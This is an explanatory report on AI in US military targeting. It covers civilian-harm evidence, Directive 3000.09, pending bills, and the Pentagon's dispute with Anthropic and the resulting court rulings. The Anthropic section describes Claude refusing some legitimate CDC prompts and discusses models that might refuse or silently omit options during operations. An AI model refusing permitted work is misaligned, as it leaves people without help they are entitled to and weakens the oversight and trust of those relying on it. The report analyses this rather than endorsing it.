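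The case for AI starts with the causes of civilian deaths, which *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) studied using thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. It describes a pilot who connected information about a threat with the wrong location and hit civilians and friendly forces. Software could plausibly catch this type of mistake by checking the location against other data. It could also have compared the Minab entry with a recent satellite image. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* presents both this hope and the opposing view that technology can't replace the professional judgment of the people who fight.

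These are reasons to think AI could help, but they aren't measurements of deaths avoided. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The Somalia figures can't be used to evaluate that claim, because they end in 2019 and the Army only began testing Palantir's system for targeting in 2020. No public study compares civilian harm in similar strikes with and without the current software.

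Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from unchallenged assumptions, and that AI which merely copies existing tasks "can speed up that type of error". He added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. Lewis's account seems to explain Minab better than a rogue algorithm or simple human carelessness does. The military had software that could process targets quickly, but nothing that forced anyone to respond to a warning about old intelligence.

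Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that militaries connect several AI systems, each of which builds on the flawed output of the one before. If three systems are each right 95 percent of the time and none corrects another, all three are right only about 86 percent of the time. But a later stage can catch an earlier mistake, so a chain is not always less accurate than the individual systems. In Minab, the reported failures to pass on and correct information were mostly between people and databases.

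Better identification also can't prevent civilian deaths in strikes on correctly identified targets. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Pentagon accepted that US strikes on Ras Isa port in Yemen in April 2025 had killed 80 civilians. Most of the dead were port staff. US forces had meant to hit the port, so a model that correctly labelled it as a port would not have prevented these deaths. A better estimate of how many people were at work might have, if commanders had acted on it.

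Total civilian deaths also depend on the number of strikes. If AI had halved civilian deaths per strike in Somalia while strikes rose from 64 to 153, total civilian deaths would still have risen from 25 to about 30. An advocate could truthfully cite the lower rate, and a critic the higher total. An advocate might add that more strikes could save lives by shortening a war, but the war with Iran had not ended nine months after the first strikes.

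### The records that would settle it

For Minab, investigators would need the edit history of the database entry, the route the 2019 note took, and a log of who dismissed the warnings. They would also need Maven's record of the target, to see whether software proposed it, raised its rank or only passed along a choice people had already made. Much of this could be in the unpublished report. The Pentagon could release a version without sources and methods, as it has done with other investigations.

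To find out whether AI generally raises or lowers civilian harm, researchers would need the same information about every strike, including those that went well. They would need to know the software's role, the type of target, the rules of engagement in force and the results of a civilian harm assessment, made even when nobody has complained. They would also need records of rejected targets and cancelled attacks, because strike records alone would miss harm that the software helped to avoid. They could then compare similar strikes by units that received the software at different times.

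A study would need about 680 strikes in each group to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from one in seven to one in five in the share of strikes that harm civilians. Somalia had 217 strikes across both periods. The 13,000 targets in Iran would be more than enough if some strikes did not depend on AI and the military checked for civilian harm in the same way after every strike.

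Congress already requires an annual report on civilian casualties. The edition published in August 2026 covers only incidents in 2025, so the Iran campaign should first appear in the next one. The Pentagon said it did not know AI's role in the strikes of February 2024. If it added a field to the report for AI's role in each strike, it would not have to give that answer again.

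## US rules on human judgment and Congress's attempts to write them into law

No federal statute specifies how much human judgment a conventional strike requires. The main rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, a policy the department wrote for itself in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. It governs weapons, so it has little effect on software that only proposes targets. In 2026 the President ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, and committees in both chambers of Congress drafted their own rules.

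### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The requirement covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, for which an operator selects the targets.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The department's research chief joins them for the first review and its acquisition chief for the second. Among other things, they check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended and that, if it can't, it will stop or request an operator's input.

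Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised autonomous weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. Aegis in its automatic mode fits that description when it protects its own ship. Autonomous systems, such as radar jammers, that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are also exempt. For any other weapon, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need, but can't waive the legal review.

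Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends partly on how people use it. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* uses much the same definitions as the directive. It classes a missile that finds its target after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that the seeker will detect only the targets the crew selected. A missile fired at a warship with no other vessels nearby meets that test, but the same missile may fail it if a ferry might sail into the search area.

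The Arms Control Association points out that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition. The US government told a United Nations meeting in 2018 that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible, because the right level differs between weapons, settings and even functions of one weapon. It also said the standard doesn't require manual control of the weapon, so the directive does not require a human in the loop. Officials could decide that a commander exercised enough judgment by choosing a search area and a type of target an hour before the weapon found anything.

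### Why target-recommending software falls outside the directive

Suppose the Maven Smart System labels the covered truck from earlier sections as a probable launcher and puts it at the top of the queue. An officer approves the strike, and an aircraft drops a bomb on the coordinates. The software helped select the truck but can't fire, and the bomb didn't select anything, so neither is an autonomous weapon system under the directive. The software therefore doesn't have to go through the senior review.

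Engineers would need approval from three senior officials, before development and again before fielding, to load the same detection model onto a drone that could attack without an officer's approval. The model could mistake a shadow for a missile in either system, but the directive treats the officer's approval as the safeguard that justifies the different requirements.

The boundary is not always as clear as in this example. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as alerting an operator to possible targets and ranking targets already selected. Software built into a missile launcher can therefore be part of a weapon that the directive covers, although the weapon would still not need the senior review. A lawyer could argue that Maven has also become part of a weapon, since it sends fire orders to artillery units. But the House Armed Services Committee's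 *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* lists software that recommends targets separately from autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The committee would hardly have needed to list it separately if it thought the directive already covered it.

The law of war, the rules of engagement and targeting doctrine all apply to a strike that begins with a Maven nomination. But those rules mostly govern what people do with a nomination, and they set no standard for how good the software must be before anyone may rely on it.

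### The orders of January and June 2026

On 9 January 2026, the day of the department's new AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association reads this as a sign that the department would also reconsider its existing restraints. Directive 3000.09 is policy rather than law, so a use it forbids may still be legal. If the department dropped the directive, a contract that permits any lawful use would not preserve its standard.

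President Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI on 5 June that included an order for the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. A new version could bring targeting software under review, make it easier to field swarms, or both. The 2023 text was still the latest when the association reported the order in its July/August issue.

The House Armed Services Committee approved its defence bill on the same day, and that bill also required an update to the directive. The President and the committee agreed that the 2023 text needed replacing but differed on who should decide what the new one would cover, since the committee wanted the law to list required topics.

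### The Senate committee's text

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported in June that the Senate Armed Services Committee was trying to regulate this area for the first time. The committee's text largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and draws substantially on Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026). The committee's Republican majority accepted the language into the draft.

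Coons and Reed's bill would make it policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, with "continuous and rigorous human oversight". The committee also wanted a new command for robotic and autonomous systems.

The draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and would forbid using AI or autonomy to apply lethal force without them. On its own, that ban would let the Pentagon set its limits by interpreting "appropriate". The more useful clauses would require that an operator be able to supervise the system, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe. They would also require the system to give the operator enough data to monitor it.

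These clauses concern what people are able to do. They would have helped the Patriot crews of 2003 only if the crews had also had the time and information to doubt the system. An officer with 240 target nominations waiting may have every control the Senate asks for and still approve targets in batches.

The clause on records, which would require systems to keep the data and logic behind target selection, could change more in practice. After a strike on the truck, investigators could see which video the model used, what it ranked second and which reports it left out. A language model's explanations of its choices may be unreliable, so a reasonable substitute for the "logic" would be to save the model's version, instructions, searches and all its output. With such records, Central Command could have said whether AI helped select targets in the February 2024 strikes.

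On testing, the committee would write the directive's existing review into law and add criteria. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, which is the right test for a detection model facing decoys. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, even though its workload could grow.

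The draft also includes a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially valuable because they are more common than disasters. If officers reported every wrong nomination they caught, the Pentagon would learn which mistakes the software makes most often. It still wouldn't know what share of the mistakes officers catch, because they can't report the ones they miss.

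A separate section, from a bill by Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton, would have the Pentagon assess whether AI is eroding essential military skills. An analyst who now only watches drone video that AI has marked with yellow boxes may become worse at noticing when a box is wrong.

### The House provision and the bipartisan bill

Section 1513 of the House committee's May draft is the clearest attempt to extend the rules to the first decision. It covers AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, and names operational planning, target development, matching weapons to targets and recommending attacks. It would apply to Maven and, in the earlier planning example, to the agent that assumes launchers move only at night.

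The section leaves most of the substance to the Pentagon. The department would have to sort systems by risk and write rules on approval, human intervention, audits, testing and training within a year, but the House draft sets no minimum for any of these. Requirements for intervention must be "realistic and combat-effective", and approval must be "operationally responsive", so the department could choose light rules for anything urgent. It would not have to suspend any current operation while it writes the rules.

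A neighbouring section, 1512, calls for new AI systems to reach the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. If the department replaces models that quickly, test results from the spring may not apply to the models in use by autumn. Section 1513 calls for procedures after material changes to software, but the title of that item is about fielding the changes rapidly. The committee's summary uses the phrase "rapid revalidation", and how well the changes are tested will depend largely on whether the Pentagon gives more weight to speed or to revalidation.

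The *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* is much shorter. Representative Don Beyer introduced it in July with one Republican and two fellow Democrats. It would require the Secretary of Defense to identify the person responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force that involves an autonomous or AI-enabled system. It would also require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for decisions to use such a system for an intentionally lethal purpose.

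Because of the word "or" in that clause, a supervisor on the loop could satisfy it through oversight alone. The clause also applies to the decision to use the system, which for a swarm could be one decision to launch fifty drones. And a commander could argue that a strike on an apparently empty truck has no intentionally lethal purpose.

The bill's five-year verification rule is looser than the check against a non-AI source that Axios described, because it requires "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". A language model's summary of the same drone video used to produce the first label might qualify if an analyst had corrected two words of it.

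Missile defence would be exempt because, as the Aegis example showed, a ship's crew can't consult a second source in 13 seconds.

| | Senate committee, June | House committee, May draft | Beyer's bill, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that only recommends targets | Probably covered, since the text reaches AI capabilities as well as weapons | Covered by name | Probably covered, but "AI-enabled system" has no definition |
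| A person's role | Must be able to supervise, intervene and take manual control | Pentagon writes rules for each category of system | Oversight or approval of decisions to use the system |
| Records | Data and logic of target selection | Pentagon writes rules for audits and tracing | Identity of the responsible person |
| Testing | Realistic conditions, adaptive enemy | In proportion to risk | No provision |
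| Failures | Repository that includes near misses | Separate reporting program | No provision |

The definition in Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) may not cover software like Maven, even though it lists AI that generates, ranks or recommends targets. The system must also be an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, so software that runs in a command post and doesn't fire anything could fall outside the act, as it falls outside the directive.

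### Where the defence bill stood on 8 December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by 8 December 2026. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate on the committee's bill failed on 14 July by 50 to 46, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). Such votes normally need 60 to pass.

The Senate Armed Services Committee announced its negotiated text on 8 December. The House text, dated the same day, is titled the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the chambers had released two versions and had not settled all their differences.

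The committee's announcement doesn't list which AI provisions the negotiators kept. Readers can check the final act for versions of sections 1647, 1651 and 1653 of the Senate committee's bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), and section 1513 of the House draft. The negotiators may have combined, softened or dropped them. Because both chambers' drafts included a scheme for reporting AI failures, that scheme probably had a better chance of surviving than the Senate's detailed design rules.

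To become law, Beyer's bill would have to pass on its own or as part of a larger bill. Axios thought any limits on military AI would most likely come through the defence bill, which Congress passes nearly every year.

### Should the rules be in a statute?

The best argument for a statute is that the Pentagon can rewrite a directive without a vote in Congress. The June memorandum illustrated this. A secretary who found the senior review too slow could abolish it without breaking any promise to obey the law, but if a statute required the review, the secretary would have to persuade both chambers to end it.

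Supporters also want someone to be accountable when a system fails. Sofia Guerra of the advocacy group Win Without War warned of failures through "bad data or rubber-stamp approvals" in a statement published by the Office of Representative Sara Jacobs (2026). The Minab strike reportedly involved bad data, and a law that only required approval would not have corrected the data.

There is also a diplomatic argument for a statute. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) describes concern among the public and US allies that the country could be legally and ethically exposed. An ally deciding whether to share intelligence for strikes might trust a statute more than a policy the President has already ordered replaced.

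Opponents can answer that AI changes faster than statutes do. A definition written for models that label trucks may not suit agents that choose which sensors to search. If Congress gets a detail wrong, troops may be bound by it until the next annual bill. As with a nuclear ban, a cautious reading could also block something useful, such as software that checks a strike list for schools. These are good reasons to keep technical detail out of the law. The argument for flexibility would be more persuasive if the Pentagon had used its own often, but it took more than ten years to replace the first version of its directive with the 2023 update.

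The objection that a second-source check takes too long is stronger for mobile targets than for fixed ones. Suppose each check takes 20 minutes. At the average rate of the first 38 days over Iran, 342 targets a day, the checks would take 114 hours of work a day, or about 15 people on eight-hour shifts. A command with enough aircraft for that many strikes can also find 15 analysts, and it could check fixed targets before the war. But a mobile launcher that will leave in ten minutes would be gone before a 20-minute check was finished.

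Opponents also worry about rivals who accept no such limits. If an enemy's system can fire in two seconds and an American one must wait for a person, the American side may lose the exchange. This is a serious problem for missile defence and for drones fighting drones. It is much less serious for strikes on a bunker or a building in a town, because the target stays in place however fast the enemy's software is.

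These objections apply mainly to rules that take time during an attack. Testing happens beforehand, software can keep records without delaying anyone, and staff can report a near miss the next morning. Congress could put those duties into law with little harm to military effectiveness and let a directive set how many minutes or sources each kind of target requires. It would also be sensible to require the Pentagon to explain publicly why it wants to weaken that directive before doing so. The Senate committee's clauses on records and testing come close to this division, while the House draft better defines what to cover.

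### What Congress can see

Congress already receives some information about autonomous weapons. Section 251 of the fiscal 2024 defence act requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, so the committees may not learn of a change until after it takes effect. Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act requires annual reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. LawAI, a legal research group, counts a provision on autonomous weapons waivers among the notable AI measures in the fiscal 2026 act.

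All three deal with weapons. A member of Congress who read every report could learn which drones had passed the senior review, but not how often Maven's nominations are wrong. Congress's information on that subject comes mostly from hearings, briefings, budget documents and whatever the department chooses to write. Stanley's statement in May included no error rates, and the House Democrats who asked about Maven's role in Minab have received no published answer. Members may know more from classified briefings, but they can't discuss it with voters.

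A committee can demand documents, withhold money or issue a subpoena, but usually only if a majority is willing to confront the administration. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) described a year of public disputes between Congress and the Pentagon over the Iran war and firings of senior officers that some lawmakers considered political. Such disputes can make lawmakers more eager to ask questions and officials less willing to answer them.

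The House draft would require the Pentagon to keep Congress regularly informed about targeting software. The Pentagon would report on its progress after 180 days, then brief the committees on the finished policy. Until the end of 2032, it would also report at least every six months on which systems and uses it had approved, restricted or suspended. Congress would learn from these reports whether the Pentagon ever turns a system down, but not how the approved ones perform in combat.

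Gillibrand's bill would require more before the military deploys a system. It classes recommending targets and fusing intelligence for lethal strikes as "high-consequence" uses, along with autonomous weapons. An under secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs or someone more senior would have to confirm in writing that tests, legal review, logging and fallback plans were complete. The armed services committees would get 15 days' notice before deployment, with a summary of the tests and the names or posts of the people accountable. In extraordinary circumstances, notice could come up to 48 hours after deployment.

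But that notice applies to the first deployment of a category of AI, and US forces have used software to recommend targets for years. Read literally, the clause might never require notice about Maven, or about a new model inside it that behaves quite differently from the old one. Requiring notice of major changes to a system would fix this.

The gap in Beyer's bill is in its reporting requirement. The bill's one report to Congress, due after a year, would describe how far the new procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force. If a second source showed that the covered truck was carrying drainage pipes, the cancelled strike would count as force "prevented". Unless the Pentagon also reported why each strike was stopped, Congress could conclude that the rule was hindering the military when it had worked as intended.

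Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes certifying systems before the Pentagon awards a contract, so that the military and Congress have the same evidence about where a system works and where it is likely to fail. Certification would improve on staged demonstrations, but it would need to be followed by checks in the field, where conditions may differ from the tests.

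A short classified table could cover much of what is missing. For each command and type of target, it would give the number of nominations, the number that people refused, the error rate in a random sample that analysts had checked thoroughly, and the age of the intelligence at approval. Staff could compile most of it from the records the Senate committee wants systems to keep. Since officials already use GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress, the committees should also ask for the underlying data and have their own staff check a sample.

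## Disputes between the Pentagon and AI companies over limits on use

Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, had already set limits on military use while Congress was still drafting rules on human judgment. It sold Claude to the military on condition that nobody use it for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. Early in 2026 the Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic drop both conditions. The company refused, and the department labelled it a risk to national security. Two courts have since disagreed about whether the label was legal.

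### How a supplier shapes a decision in advance

Contracts are the most visible way AI companies limit military use of their models. A usage policy lists what the customer promises not to do with the model, and it limits use only to the extent that the customer keeps that promise. Judge Rita Lin explains in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy on military systems and could not directly see what the Pentagon did there. A unit that broke the policy would therefore still have received an answer from Claude.

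Training sets a deeper limit on use because it determines how the model responds to requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the standard commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. It did so because Anthropic had trained it to be careful with a whole class of requests that included the agency's work, not because anyone at the company had reviewed the prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to fix the problem. It would be worse if a cautious model left one option off a list of five. A planner who gets a refusal knows about it and can ask a colleague or another model, but would have no reason to look for a missing option.

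Suppliers can also add safeguards, which are separate software that monitors the model's inputs and outputs. On commercial Claude, safeguards can intervene during use. On Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, the safeguard only records a risk score for each prompt. It can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

A supplier can affect the department's use of a model by updating or withdrawing it, but this takes months. A deployed model doesn't change, and Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down inside the department's systems. To change Claude's behaviour, the company has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. Testers can catch a new refusal if they think of the right prompt, but testing doesn't help if the supplier decides not to offer the next version.

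Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, point out that once staff have built their work around a model, its supplier has bargaining power just because it could withdraw the model. They add that, more slowly, people adapt to whatever the model does well. If Claude wrote good supply plans but refused to answer questions about interrogation, staff might stop asking it about interrogation. Both effects can occur without bad intentions on the supplier's part.

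### The Maduro raid and the February deadline

Relations between the Pentagon and Anthropic were good until late 2025. Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. That autumn they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon said Anthropic would have to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions.

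On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Press reports in February said the military had used Claude in the operation. An Anthropic executive had apparently asked a contractor about this. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the contractor as Palantir, based on media reports in the court record. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that the episode made the department wonder whether Anthropic might "cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

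The administrative record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about the law, Claude's performance or something else. It also contains no sign that Anthropic tried to stop the use. The question could reasonably have alarmed a commander, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department before it acted that the company had no objection.

The Pentagon's position in its dispute with one company became general policy on 9 January, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts include "any lawful use" terms. Amodei and Michael kept exchanging draft language by email. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic didn't accept, Hegseth would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would bar it from military work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel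 it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin noted that the two threats were inconsistent, since one treats the company as a danger and the other as essential.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments like Defense six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that no statute allowed this ban on contractors.

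The paperwork followed. Michael wrote a four-page justification on 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That same morning Michael emailed Amodei a contract draft with the comment "I think we are very close here". On 5 March, by the district court's account, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, which put the deadline at about 1 September. (Bot Mutiny dates the order 6 March.)

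### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two statutes, so on 9 March Anthropic (2026) petitioned the federal appeals court in Washington and sued in San Francisco.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function |
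| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation and Trump's order | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: struck the designation down | 25 September: upheld the designation, 2–1 |

Lin held that section 3252 covers covert acts, and that a company that openly refuses a contract term is not a saboteur. Michael had told the court on 17 March that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a second declaration a week later dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from future updates. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, which left "trust" as the only thing that set Anthropic apart.

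The D.C. Circuit applied a broader definition. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law does not require a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department can't keep using an old one forever. Katsas had made the same point at the hearing in May, when he said AI in three months would be "totally different", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

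Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Katsas also took seriously in the ruling the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. The CDC's experience shows how something like this could happen without anyone at the company doing anything. But every supplier trains its models to refuse some things, so the worry also applies to Claude's replacements.

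The two courts disagree about the government's motive, but not strictly about the statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements, in violation of the First Amendment, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. There is evidence for both findings. Hegseth tied the February ultimatum to the contract term, but Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown, and talking to reporters has no clear bearing on whether software is safe.

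Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to give Hegseth what he asked for or "risk being designated a national security threat". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for taking the meanings of key terms from a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

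By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. Unless the court has acted since, the designation under the 2018 law is still in force in December 2026.

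BBC News reported on 5 October that the Defense Department had "ceased the use of Anthropic products" and removed them from the Maven Smart System, which is consistent with the September deadline. Lin's ruling leaves other agencies freer to buy from Anthropic. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was starting to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. The agency's use of Mythos is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

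### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and without the constraints Anthropic had wanted. In an internal memo that leaked to The Information, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", though he was judging a competitor at a difficult time for his own company. If OpenAI did keep a safety layer, it accepted the department's terms without giving up every control, because a company can promise "all lawful uses" in the contract and still deliver a model that refuses some of them.

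The evidence that Google and xAI accepted the "all lawful uses" clause is indirect. The department told Anthropic that joining GenAI.mil meant accepting it, and the platform now offers Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok as well as ChatGPT. Hegseth also told Amodei that the other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Google, xAI and OpenAI have therefore presumably accepted the clause, at least for GenAI.mil, though their terms for classified work could differ.

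The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, who signed in a personal capacity.

### Who should decide what is allowed?

The government argues that voters choose the President, Congress controls the money, and nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Amodei had already agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. So the dispute is over the narrower question of whether a company may attach conditions to what it sells.

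In reply, Amodei told Michael that Anthropic's proposed limits came from understanding how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. Anthropic also objected on grounds of conscience, and some of its supporters turned that objection into a legal claim. The *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects a developer's choice of safeguards.

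Both positions sound reasonable in general, so it helps to try them on particular requests.

A commander might want Claude to direct drones that are allowed to attack missile launchers in a town after their radio link fails, when the launchers will leave in ten minutes. Michael said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that the department could call the company in real time to request an exception. If so, the government is right that this would be unworkable in war, because the person taking the call would know nothing about the town and the launchers would be gone before the call ended. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in operations beyond its usage policy. A fixed ban known months ahead is much easier for the department to plan around, because it can buy other software for that job.

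The company's knowledge is also most useful months ahead. Suppose its tests show that Claude, acting alone, mistakes one farm truck in 20 for a launcher. In a district with 200 farm trucks, it would misidentify about ten. The commander may know every street in the district and still not know the error rate. But this argument no longer holds if the model improves enough. At one mistake in 2,000, there would be about a one-in-ten chance of a wrong target in the same district, and officials could fairly ask why the ban was still there. Amodei's statement in February described some uses as "outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do", a claim the department could test for itself.

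An official might ask Claude to combine purchased location data with social media posts and name everyone who attended a series of demonstrations. This might be lawful, since existing statutes were not written with such a tool in mind. Anthropic did say that Claude might gather more about Americans than the user intended, but a model that did the job perfectly would be more alarming, so the company's case has to rest on conscience more than on accuracy. The government's case is also weaker here, because commanders have no special expertise in the matter and, if the law has a gap, Congress is the elected body that should fill it. An "any lawful use" standard lets the executive branch use the gap until Congress does so.

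Anthropic's two restrictions would not stop military staff from asking Claude to help rank a thousand buildings as targets for the first night of a war. In June, Amodei told Bloomberg that the company didn't know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike on the school in Minab, and that such a use would not have crossed its red lines. The restriction on weapons protects the last decision, but the company and the department never disagreed about letting a model help with the first. These terms will therefore probably do little to keep bad targets off the list.

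The democratic argument clearly justifies buying from another company, which Lin's ruling allows and Amodei had offered to help with. It is less clear whether the argument justifies anything more. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the department needed a "clean break" because contractors had built Claude into their own products and checking each one would have been slow. A month earlier, the government had also told Lin that it needed more than its ordinary powers to deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin found that ordinary procurement rules already seem to cover risky subcontractors, and she found no explanation in the record of why those rules would be inadequate.

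Under the tougher approach, a supplier that fears a designation has less reason to tell the department what its model fails at, which the department needs to know. Neither ruling measures this drawback.

### Decision sovereignty

Wei and Shu say the state stands to lose "decision sovereignty", its ability to keep authority over a decision that uses AI. They divide it into six parts. The last column of the table shows how each part applied to Claude before the ban, based mostly on the court record.

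| Part | Control over | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which outputs may inform which actions | The department, apart from the two contract bans |
| Routing | Which model, fallback or reviewer gets each task | Presumably the department and its contractors |
| Version | When to replace a model or go back to an old one | Shared: Anthropic trained new versions, the department approved them |
| Constraint | What the system refuses and when it refers a case upward | Largely Anthropic for refusals, through training |
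| Audit | Logs and the means to review them | Mostly the department, since Anthropic couldn't see its prompts |
| Action | Final approval | The department |

An officer can have full control over the final decision and still lack sovereignty. In Wei and Shu's terms, a human may be in the loop while an outside supplier effectively determines the options. For example, the model's training may keep one option from appearing on the officer's screen.

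The table also shows that the new contracts change little. "Any lawful use" removes the exceptions in the first row but not the refusals in the fourth, because OpenAI, Google and xAI also train their models to refuse some requests. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box" at the May hearing. The models the department has replaced it with are black boxes too. Changing models also doesn't reduce the department's dependence on Palantir, which supplies the software around them.

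Wei and Shu propose making models replaceable. The state would own a layer of software that assigns tasks, applies the rules, keeps the logs and requires human approval, and any company's model could plug into it. This is sensible, and 180 days to remove one supplier suggests that the department wasn't close to it. But the paper reports no experiment, and the inner workings of the design it promotes are a trade secret, so outsiders can't judge whether it works. Swapping models is also risky because two models can return lists in the same format but make quite different mistakes. Staff who have learned to distrust one model's labels in snow would have to learn the next model's weaknesses from scratch.

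Sovereignty also doesn't guarantee good judgment. A military that controlled all six parts could still bomb a school because of an outdated database entry.

Wei and Shu would ask of any system whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification. A command could test this by switching off its main model without warning halfway through an exercise, timing the staff's recovery and checking which targets had changed position on the target list.

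## What decision authority has to do with export controls

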